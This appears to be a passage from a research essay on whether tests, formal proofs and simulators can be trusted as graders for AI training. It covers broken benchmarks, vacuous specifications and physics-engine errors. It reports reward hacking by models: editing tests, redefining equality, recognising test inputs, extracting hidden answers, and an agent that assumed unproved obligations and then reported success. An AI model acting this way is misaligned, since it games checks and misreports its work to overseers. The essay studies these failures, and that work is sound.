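The opposite fault wastes good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix without that function failed.
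- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%.

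OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the flagged problems are strict tests or vague and misleading descriptions. Engineers named low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main issue in 9.4% of tasks, while the company's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The true share of tasks with low-coverage tests is probably higher, because the audit looked closely only at tasks that an initial filter had flagged, and Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests on SWE-Bench Pro about as often as on SWE-bench Verified.

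A strict test used in training withholds reward from correct solutions and can also reward a policy for remembering the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the task description did not require. Django had added that option in a later version, and the model's reasoning mentioned it.

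Tests that reject correct solutions lower a benchmark score and tests that accept wrong ones raise it, so the score can look plausible even when both errors occur. If 10 of 100 correct solutions fail and 10 wrong ones pass, the score is right but 20 verdicts are wrong. A policy trained on those verdicts would learn from all 20 errors.

### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it does what the bug report asks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch.

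The maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests, after an adjustment for their strictness. They accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time, so METR counted a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time as scoring 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the automated ones.

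Some refusals were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. Others were for wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. These problems are also part of the specification gap, but a test that runs the program can't detect them.

Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the models had one attempt each and no chance to do so. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. All the models are now old. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, for which human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study.

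### Passing without doing the task

Most of the wrong solutions described so far could be honest mistakes. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the check without doing the intended task, is hard to distinguish from an ordinary bug from the code alone. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing tests so that they contradicted the task description. They told models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. Because a correct program fails the changed tests, a model can pass them only by cheating.

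GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong expected result. The models used four general methods to pass: editing the tests, changing what "equal" means so that comparisons succeed, returning different answers on repeated calls, and recognizing the test inputs.

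Instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under strict ones. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to flag a faulty task and stop cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. These rates therefore apply to a model in a particular set-up, and they could change considerably with the model's next round of training.

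*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that models can solve without cheating. In each of the 30 tasks, the model must write a whole program, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests check combinations that the task description also requires. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query.

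Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the difference was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Tasks averaged 59 visible tests. If those had been drawn at random from the same kind of use as the hidden tests, a finished program that passed them all would fail at most about 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. The observed gap was about nine times as large, which suggests how little passing hand-picked tests can guarantee.

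The gap also grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Letting agents search longer didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. The term clearly fits one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which looked up the test inputs in a table. Features that work separately but not together may just be poor engineering. The passed tests are equally misleading in both cases, but only the lookup table suggests that a model is aiming at the tests.

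Stronger models had smaller gaps in this experiment, while in Rajan's they broke the tests more often. The results probably differ because Rajan asked for exploits and Zhao and colleagues asked for working programs, and stronger models are better at producing both. Training that rewards only passed tests does not distinguish between the two, so it will favour whichever the policy finds more easily. On long or impossible tasks, that may well be the exploit, and there is some evidence that cheating learned this way spreads to other behaviour.

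### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

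| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding those attempts removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure includes tasks the model never did. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

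In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. This finding is good evidence that the scoring system belongs to the trusted base.

### Better tests

Adding tests helps, but running more of the existing ones may not be enough. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found wrong patches that passed every test the project's developers had written. Targeted tests do better, but they take work. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. His attacker still broke 23 of the 100 tasks he sampled from the repaired version, with a single round of attempts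 at each. The graders for 61 science tasks from another benchmark all withstood a stronger attack, by an agent that could keep trying.

Models can write the extra tests if someone checks them against a correct solution. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected correct code. He filtered those out and had a model judge whether the remaining tests blocked the exploits. He could check 42 of its "yes" verdicts by running the code, and 16 were wrong. When he relied on running the code instead of the model's judgment, he got working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data. Yao and colleagues reduced the cost by reusing each new test on every other solution to the same task. On three benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty solutions at 15.4% of the cost. But both methods need a correct solution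 to start from, which new software usually lacks.

In property-based testing, the tester states a property that every output should have, and a program generates inputs at random. For a sorting function, the properties could be that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. Testing these properties will miss a bug that drops duplicates unless the generator produces a list that contains some. If each list has ten whole numbers between one and a million, there is only a 4% chance that any of 1,000 random lists contains a duplicate. With numbers between one and ten, almost every list has one.

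The 3% bound applies to property-based tests only if the inputs in actual use follow the same distribution as the generator's. The generator also needs fresh random numbers each time, or a policy can learn to recognize the test inputs, as one of Rajan's wrong fixes did. The tester still has to think of the right properties.

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs and usually checks for crashes and memory errors. It is very good at finding these, partly because nobody has to work out the right output for each input. For the same reason, it provides little evidence that the output is right. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list would pass because it never crashes. Random inputs also rarely hit a specific trigger. If a program misbehaves on a single 64-bit value, a billion random values have about one chance in 18 billion of including it. Many fuzzers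 improve on this by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches, but a policy that deliberately hides a fault could make the trigger hard to reach.

Isolation protects the tests and the scorer from the program's author. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and kept scores up, but models could still recognize the test inputs. Isolation also has to cover the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

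None of this helps if the tests are too weak. The patch that truncated the compressed file passed the official test without tampering with anything. Hiding the tests also doesn't keep a policy from adapting to them during training, because every reward carries information about what they accept. Developers can keep a second set of tests out of training and use it only at the end, but it gives a weaker guarantee if they also use it to choose among finished programs. If a program passes 100 fresh random inputs, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%. If those inputs were used to choose it from 20 programs, the bound rises to about 6%.

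## What a proof about a program certifies

A program that passes 100 fresh random tests may still fail on about 3% of inputs. A proof rules this out, because it covers every input the specification allows. But the specification may require very little. In one experiment, a verifier accepted 99.1% of a model's programs, but only about one in 19 of those included any statement about what the output should be.

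### From contract to proof obligations

A program's contract consists of preconditions, which the inputs must meet, and postconditions, which the result must meet. The function below finds the largest number in an array. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
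  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition that the array isn't empty. The two "ensures" lines are the postconditions that m is at least as large as every element and that m is one of the elements. The invariants are facts that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The verifier needs them because it can't check the loop pass by pass when the loop may run any number of times.

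From this text Dafny generates proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the program to meet its contract:

- **Start:** if the array isn't empty, the invariants hold when m is a[0] and i is 1.
- **Step:** if the invariants hold and i is less than the length, they still hold after one more pass.
- **End:** if the invariants hold and i is no longer less than the length, the postconditions hold.
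- **Safety:** every array index is within bounds.
- **Termination:** the length minus i shrinks with every pass and never goes below zero.

The "End" obligation is easy to check by hand. The first invariant is that i is at most the length, and the loop has stopped, so i equals the length. Substituting the length for i turns the other two invariants into the two postconditions.

Dafny sends the obligations to an automatic solver, Z3. Z3 looks for values that make an obligation's assumptions true and its conclusion false, and the obligation holds if Z3 can prove that none exist. Z3 sometimes fails to reach an answer, so Dafny rejects some correct programs. Verus does much the same for Rust. GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK (a subset of the language Ada), uses several solvers. In Lean, an obligation is a theorem, and the kernel checks its proof. Users of the other tools have to trust the solver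 and the code that translates programs into obligations, both of which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

There are about 2 × 10^96 arrays of ten 32-bit numbers, and this proof covers all of them and every other length. It doesn't cover the empty array, which the precondition excludes. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the general claim for a program C with precondition P and postcondition Q as:

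for all x and y, if P(x) and y = C(x), then Q(x, y)

This is easy to satisfy if Q allows nearly everything, or if no input meets P, as with a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other.

### A maximum function that returns 0

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that is meant to return the maximum of its inputs, but whose postcondition requires only a non-negative result. A version that always returns 0 passes Dafny's verifier, although the maximum of 5, 3 and 7 is 7. They argue that "verified" mixes up three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the contract refers to a separately written specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

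To measure the difference, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs in the style of an earlier system, for later conversion to Python. On HumanEval, Claude made ten attempts at each of 164 problems, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that used a definition from the specification file. The 1.9% partly reflects a convention, since a postcondition written directly into the program can also be good. The 5.3% is harder to excuse because it counts postconditions of either kind. The prompt's example had listed expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. So for most of the accepted programs, Dafny proved little more than that they would terminate without certain errors.

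The programs were mostly right all the same, since 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's tests. The proofs just weren't evidence of it.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose contract doesn't use a definition from the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. A faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or a faulty test could explain some of these failures, so the percentages are an upper estimate of how often the specification caused the failure.

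### When the model writes its own specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of the specification gap for programs. Its benchmark has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, a model reads a requirement in English, writes a specification, and then writes a program that must verify against it.

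People had already broken each requirement into a list of obligations. A solver then checked whether the model's specification implied each obligation. For preconditions it checked the reverse, so that a model couldn't make its task easier by excluding inputs. No language model judged the specifications. The method gives no credit for specifications it can't interpret, so it may miss some good ones.

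These are averages for four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5) with one attempt each:

| Language | Program verified | Verified, and specification covered the whole requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Java | 81.5% | 47.0% |
| Rust | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| Python | 74.5% | 63.0% |

Overall, 71% of the programs passed verification, but only about 44% passed against a complete specification. C probably does worst because its specifications must also define which memory a function may read and change.

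Letting a model repair its program after a failed proof raises the number of verified programs much more than the number of complete successes. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 34 verified C programs to 60, but only from 8 complete successes to 11. Stronger specifications are generally harder to prove, so improving the specifications can lower the number of verified programs. When Kimi had to list the requirements before formalizing them, its Rust specifications covered more of them, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60.

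### People write flawed specifications too

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with a human-written specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found 80 of those specifications arguably wrong. They had three coding agents write their own specifications and try to prove them equivalent to the official ones. When that failed, the agents had to argue which version was wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed all 80 findings and accepted them.

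In 48 of the 80, the author had misused Lean's notation rather than misunderstood the problem. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to say that if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element. Written with "and", it also requires the list to be non-empty, which no program can guarantee.

As with misstated theorems, a prover tends to miss the mistakes that make its task easier. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 certified programs for 34 of the 81 flawed entries (the 80 with flawed specifications and one with a faulty helper definition). These included 13 of the 17 entries where the mistake seemed to weaken the specification, but only 21 of the other 64.

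### Current success rates

Agents no longer find it very hard to prove a program correct against a sound specification, at least when the program is short. The table combines results from Sosso, Qian and Vempaty's teams with those from *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes proofs for Rust projects.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the specification | System | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
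| CLEVER, 78 sound entries | People | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.3% |
| CLEVER, 157 feasible entries | The agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 96.2% |
| VERINA, 183 sound entries, proof only | People | Numina-Lean-Agent with Opus 4.5 | 86.9% |
| Self-Spec, 400 problems | People | Claude Sonnet 5 with repair | 97.8% |
| Self-Spec, 400 problems | The model | Claude Sonnet 5 with repair | 65.5% |
| VeriContest, 687 problems | The model | Vempaty and colleagues' system with Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of attempts |
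| Rust projects with many files | Already in the project | KVerus | 51.0% |

Different judges assessed the specifications in the two rows where agents and models wrote their own and scored well. In the CLEVER row, the agent itself decided whether its specification was a valid reading of the problem, and Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments. In the Self-Spec row, a solver compared the specification with the list that people had prepared. The 30-point difference between the results may therefore be due as much to the judges as to the tasks. Under CLEVER's own rule, which requires a proof that the two specifications are equivalent, no agent succeeded on more than 59 of the 161 entries. In the original evaluation, which used older models and allowed ten minutes per problem, the highest number was one.

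Most of these models already have stronger successors. KVerus proved about half of its targets in the multi-file Rust projects, which are closer to ordinary software than the other benchmarks.

### Training towards weak specifications

Reinforcement learning makes weak specifications more common if they earn the same reward as strong ones. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. When the reward came only from Dafny's compiler and verifier, more and more of the outputs passed verification, but the share with a specification at least as strong as the reference kept falling. The models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

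Yan and colleagues then added a reward for meeting two further conditions, which Dafny can also check:

- reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The first condition stops the model from excluding inputs, and the second stops it from guaranteeing less than the reference does. With this reward, slightly fewer outputs verified, but their quality stopped falling. On a harder set of programs, 14.0% of the largest model's outputs verified and 7.7% were at least as strong as the reference. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references for the training data, so the reward still did not require anything those references left out.

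A policy can also exploit weak specifications that someone else wrote. In Tan's (2026) thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, training on programming problems with fixed Dafny specifications raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the programs met the specification without solving the problem. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications, a new run that let the model respond to the verifier's errors rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in more than the filtering, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

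### 49,280 proved obligations and a wrong key

The largest example of agents verifying practical software comes from a German security company. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes how agents running GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote cryptographic libraries, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, including a human-written hash map, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. Philipp supervised the agents but wrote no code or proofs for them.

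These proofs differ a lot in strength. For the hash functions, the AES cipher, the X25519 key exchange and the hash map, GNATprove showed that the code computes the specified function. For all the post-quantum encryption and signature schemes and most of the protocol code, it showed only that certain errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, can't happen at run time.

Two serious defects were in code with the weaker kind of proof:

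- FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The official test values for that size passed, and those for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.
- In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, both sides compute keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The initial handshake still worked because it doesn't use the resulting keys, but the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH.

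Both defects are better described as cases of a missing specification, since nobody had formally stated what the functions should compute, though Philipp presents the FrodoKEM defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The SSH defect also shows why it matters who wrote the program at the other end of the connection, because two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without trouble.

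The agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an early version, it added commands telling GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this, so the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. He couldn't ban exclusions completely because network code legitimately needs them, so they now depend on human review.

Philipp estimates that FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. This is a single comparison, and both approaches produced only the weaker kind of proof.

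### Assumptions outside the proof

Even a complete specification describes only part of a running system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover.

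The main proof about seL4, a small operating-system kernel, shows that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Yan and colleagues say it took about 20 person-years. The kernel's developers state that the proof assumes the hardware works as described, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct, the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and any devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy or switched off. For some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the machine code, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler. Philipp's collection has no such proof.

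In 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent fuzz lean-zip, a Lean compression library with a machine-checked proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program tried to allocate an enormous array, the runtime's size calculation could wrap around to a small number, and the program would then write past the end of the allocated memory. The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

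### Testing the specification

Mutation testing works on contracts too, with a failed proof in place of a failed test. Suppose someone left out the second postcondition of Max, that m is one of the elements. If we then add 1 to m after the loop, the program is wrong but still verifies, which reveals the omission. A failed proof is less informative. If we instead start m at a[0] + 1, the proof fails because an invariant no longer holds, even though the weakened contract would allow the result. Counting such failures in the contract's favor makes it look stronger than it is.

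Another test runs the specification on examples. Nair and colleagues measure how many correct outputs it accepts, how many wrong outputs it rejects, and how many of the required inputs it allows. A specification for Max, for example, should accept 7 for the input 5, 3, 7 and reject 0 and 8. The third measurement matters because a specification can score perfectly on the first two while allowing none of the required inputs. Nair and colleagues wrote such a specification to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

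Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and hidden tests, and applied a further set of checks, which included running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 40.7% of the programs passed every check.

Comparing a specification with a second, independently written one can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 identified 72 of the 81 flawed entries by comparing specifications, but only 41 when it tried to write and verify programs against the official ones. It also wrongly flagged 8 sound entries. Independence is hard to guarantee. On one entry, GPT-5.4's specification contained the same mistake as the official one, and GPT-5.4 proved the two equivalent. Two specifications that no program can meet also count as equivalent under CLEVER's rule. Sometimes two specifications differ but both are reasonable, because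 the English description is ambiguous. Claude wrote valid specifications for 77 of the 80 sound entries in its first two runs, but matched the official version on only 61.

Someone then has to decide what the description meant. KVerus's proofs verified 23 functions in the memory manager of an operating-system kernel, but engineers reviewed the proofs before accepting them and had to repair some incorrect specifications. Human review is fallible, as CLEVER's 80 flawed specifications show, but reviewers can concentrate on omissions because a specification that demands too much usually causes a proof to fail. They can look for omissions by trying to find a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as one that always returns 0.

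## Can simulators serve as fixed graders?

A proof about a robot's control software doesn't establish that the robot will stay on its feet, because that also depends on its motors and the floor. Engineers usually test this in a simulator first, and developers now also use simulators to grade models during training. A simulator applies the same rules to every design, so it is as fixed as Lean's kernel. But it isn't sound like the kernel, because it only approximates the world. In one recent experiment with a surgical robot, removing one component lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot.

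### Four sources of error

Suppose a walking robot has a springy ankle, which the simulator treats as a weight on a spring. The simulated motion can be wrong for four reasons:

- **Model form:** the equations leave something out. Without friction, the simulated weight bounces forever, while a real one slows down.
- **Parameters:** the equations are right but a number in them is wrong. If the real spring oscillates at 9.5 radians per second and the simulator uses 10, the two weights are on opposite sides after about six seconds.
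- **Discretization:** the computer replaces continuous motion with small steps and stops its calculations early. *DeVI* (2026) explains that rigid-body engines spend a fixed number of iterations on contacts, so simulated fingers can sink slightly into the objects they hold.
- **Code:** the program has a bug. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) reports that the simulator Isaac Gym registered collisions between robots in supposedly separate virtual environments.

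Engineers use verification to look for the last two kinds of error and validation to look for the first two. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, defines verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". NAFEMS's *Verification and Validation* divides verification into code verification, which compares the software's output with known answers to test problems, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular run.

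In principle, someone could prove that a simulator solves its equations to within a stated error. But checking that the equations fit a real ankle requires measurements, as does checking a world model in guaranteed safe AI. Measurements show how well the equations fit only under the conditions in which they were taken, and training can take a policy well outside those conditions.

### Free energy from a time step

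A frictionless spring follows the equation x″ = −ω²x, where x is the weight's position. The simplest way to simulate it is explicit Euler, which updates the position x and velocity v once every h seconds:

```
x_new = x + h·v
v_new = v − h·ω²·x
```

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and it should stay constant. Substituting the new values gives

E_new = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + ω²h²)E

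because the terms containing xv cancel. With ω = 10 and h = 0.01, the energy grows by 1% per step. One simulated second has 100 steps, so the energy grows 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times. After ten seconds it has grown about 21,000 times.

Suppose the reward is the height of the robot's jump. The robot will jump higher in attempts where its ankle happens to vibrate before take-off, so training makes those attempts more common. This doesn't require the policy to encode anything about numerical methods. If the policy can also stiffen the ankle, doing so can increase the reward further, because doubling ω raises the growth in one second from 2.7 times to about 50 times.

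A small change to the program removes this reward. The symplectic Euler method updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the position:

```
v_new = v − h·ω²·x
x_new = x + h·v_new
```

This method keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant. The last term is at most hω/2 times the sum of the other two, and hω/2 is 5% here. If the weight starts at rest, its energy therefore stays within about 5% of its initial value however long the simulation runs. The method works only if hω is below 2, and motors and collisions can break the guarantee, but it takes no more computation than explicit Euler. Many physics engines use it or a similar method.

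Solution verification, here rerunning the best attempts with smaller time steps, can also catch this exploit. Halving the time step reduces explicit Euler's energy growth in one second from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.65, whereas a real improvement would barely change. Smaller steps won't reveal missing friction, though, because friction is missing at every step size.

### Levitating solar panels

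Researchers have long told stories about such exploits, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects many from evolutionary algorithms. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), retells one about a six-legged robot that met its criterion without violating physics, by flipping upside down and moving quickly with its feet off the ground.

Other cases did involve faulty physics. In a 2020 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. The simulated players could push themselves forward even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders. The hiders found that they could push a ramp through the wall by moving it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers couldn't use it.

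The clearest recent case is Google's *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), in which a language model wrote code for solar-panel structures and an optics simulator scored each structure by the energy it would collect in a day. The first top-scoring structures collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel in simulation, but some of their panels hung in mid-air because the simulator did not model gravity. This was an error of model form, though perhaps a mild one, since thin posts might have held the panels up.

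After the researchers required every panel to connect to the ground, the search exploited a discretization error. It produced overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator failed to register some of these surfaces, so light passed through solid panels and several panels could absorb the same light. A coding agent, directed by an expert, identified both exploits and wrote the patches. With the patches in place, the best design collected 2.9% more than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area, a much smaller gain than the unpatched scores had indicated.

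### A can that flies out of its basket

Simulator errors can also make good work fail. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated cases where a robot placed a can in a basket and the can then shot out. In one episode, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second although no part of the robot was touching it.

The cause was a fixed threshold in version 5.3.1 of the physics engine PhysX. The engine mishandled the small pieces that make up a thin basket wall and typically calculated that the can overlapped the wall by 21.5 millimetres when the two weren't touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one step of 4 milliseconds, which requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

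On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures included such an ejection. The researchers replayed these episodes with the same robot actions but limited how fast the engine could separate objects, and 21 of the 40 passed. Of 19 successes that included an ejection, 10 failed on replay. A lower threshold, which PhysX 5.4.0 already has, fixed the underlying cause. The same model then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89. The fix also made the ranking of five models match their ranking on a real robot.

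Zhou and colleagues tested only finished policies. If they had trained a policy against the faulty engine, many correct placements would have earned no reward, and the policy might have learned to avoid thin-walled baskets.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how something behaves in a simulator and in the world. Robotics researchers have three main ways to reduce it.

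System identification means measuring the real machine and fitting the simulator's parameters to the measurements. For the ankle, someone could time one oscillation. If it takes 0.66 seconds, ω is 2π/0.66, or about 9.5. Engineers working on the four-legged robot ANYmal have also fitted neural networks to its motors' behaviour.

Domain randomization varies the simulator during training so that the policy can't depend on exact values. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) trains a robot hand with randomly varied object masses and friction, errors in the objects' apparent positions and sizes, and delayed observations. This helps if the real values fall within the range used in training, but it doesn't correct an error that every variation shares. For example, explicit Euler integration adds energy to the ankle whatever its stiffness.

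The third method adds real data. *DEXTERA* (2026) compares three kinds of policy trained only in simulation with versions that also learned from a limited number of real demonstrations. Real-world success rates were 15.8% to 36.7% for the policies trained only in simulation and rose to 55.8% to 67.5% with the demonstrations.

Two other studies ran the same policies in simulation and on hardware. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a surgeon's retractor, the tool that holds a wound open. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares humanoid robots trained on real and simulated demonstrations. The DEXTERA rows below are averages over the three kinds of policy.

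| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| *SimRetract*, complete | 94% | 90% |
| *SimRetract*, without the mask that marks the instrument | 88% | 22% |
| *Zero-HLM*, real demonstrations | 31% | 40% |
| *Zero-HLM*, simulated demonstrations | 39% | 35% |
| *DEXTERA*, simulation only | 62% | 29% |
| *DEXTERA*, with real demonstrations | 67% | 62% |

Policies trained in simulation can work well on real robots. The humanoid in *FetchMan* (2026) was trained without real data and still completed 73.3% of its real-world tasks, which involved walking to an object and grasping it. But with a different component for processing camera images, a policy that scored 42% in simulation completed none of the full tasks on the robot.

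These results call for caution in using a simulator as a grader, because a grader has to compare alternatives. The two SimRetract policies scored almost the same in simulation, but one was nearly useless on the robot. The simulator also ranked the two Zero-HLM policies in the wrong order, although those differences are small.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) reports that choosing better randomization ranges reduced the gap on a stacking task from 30 to 7 points. Its figures warrant some caution because one of the gains it describes as largest is smaller than its average gain.

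### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some developers replace the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what happens next. The network is fast, but it is learned, so it doesn't count as a mechanical checker. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, a policy learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in the imitation, though they would have shot in the real game.

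Checking a learned simulator's predictions may not be enough to validate it. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, fine-tuned 18 copies of a published learned simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained inside 13 of them failed in a conventional physics engine, while the original had produced policies that walked. The study covered one robot and used no hardware, but it suggests that validation should include training a policy and testing it.

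### Grading language models

Simulators can now provide rewards for language models' designs or answers. In *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026), a model sets the parameters of neutron-scattering instruments, and the simulator McStas traces neutrons through each design. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B solved 76.7% of new tasks, up from 11.3%. A second training run reached 69.0%.

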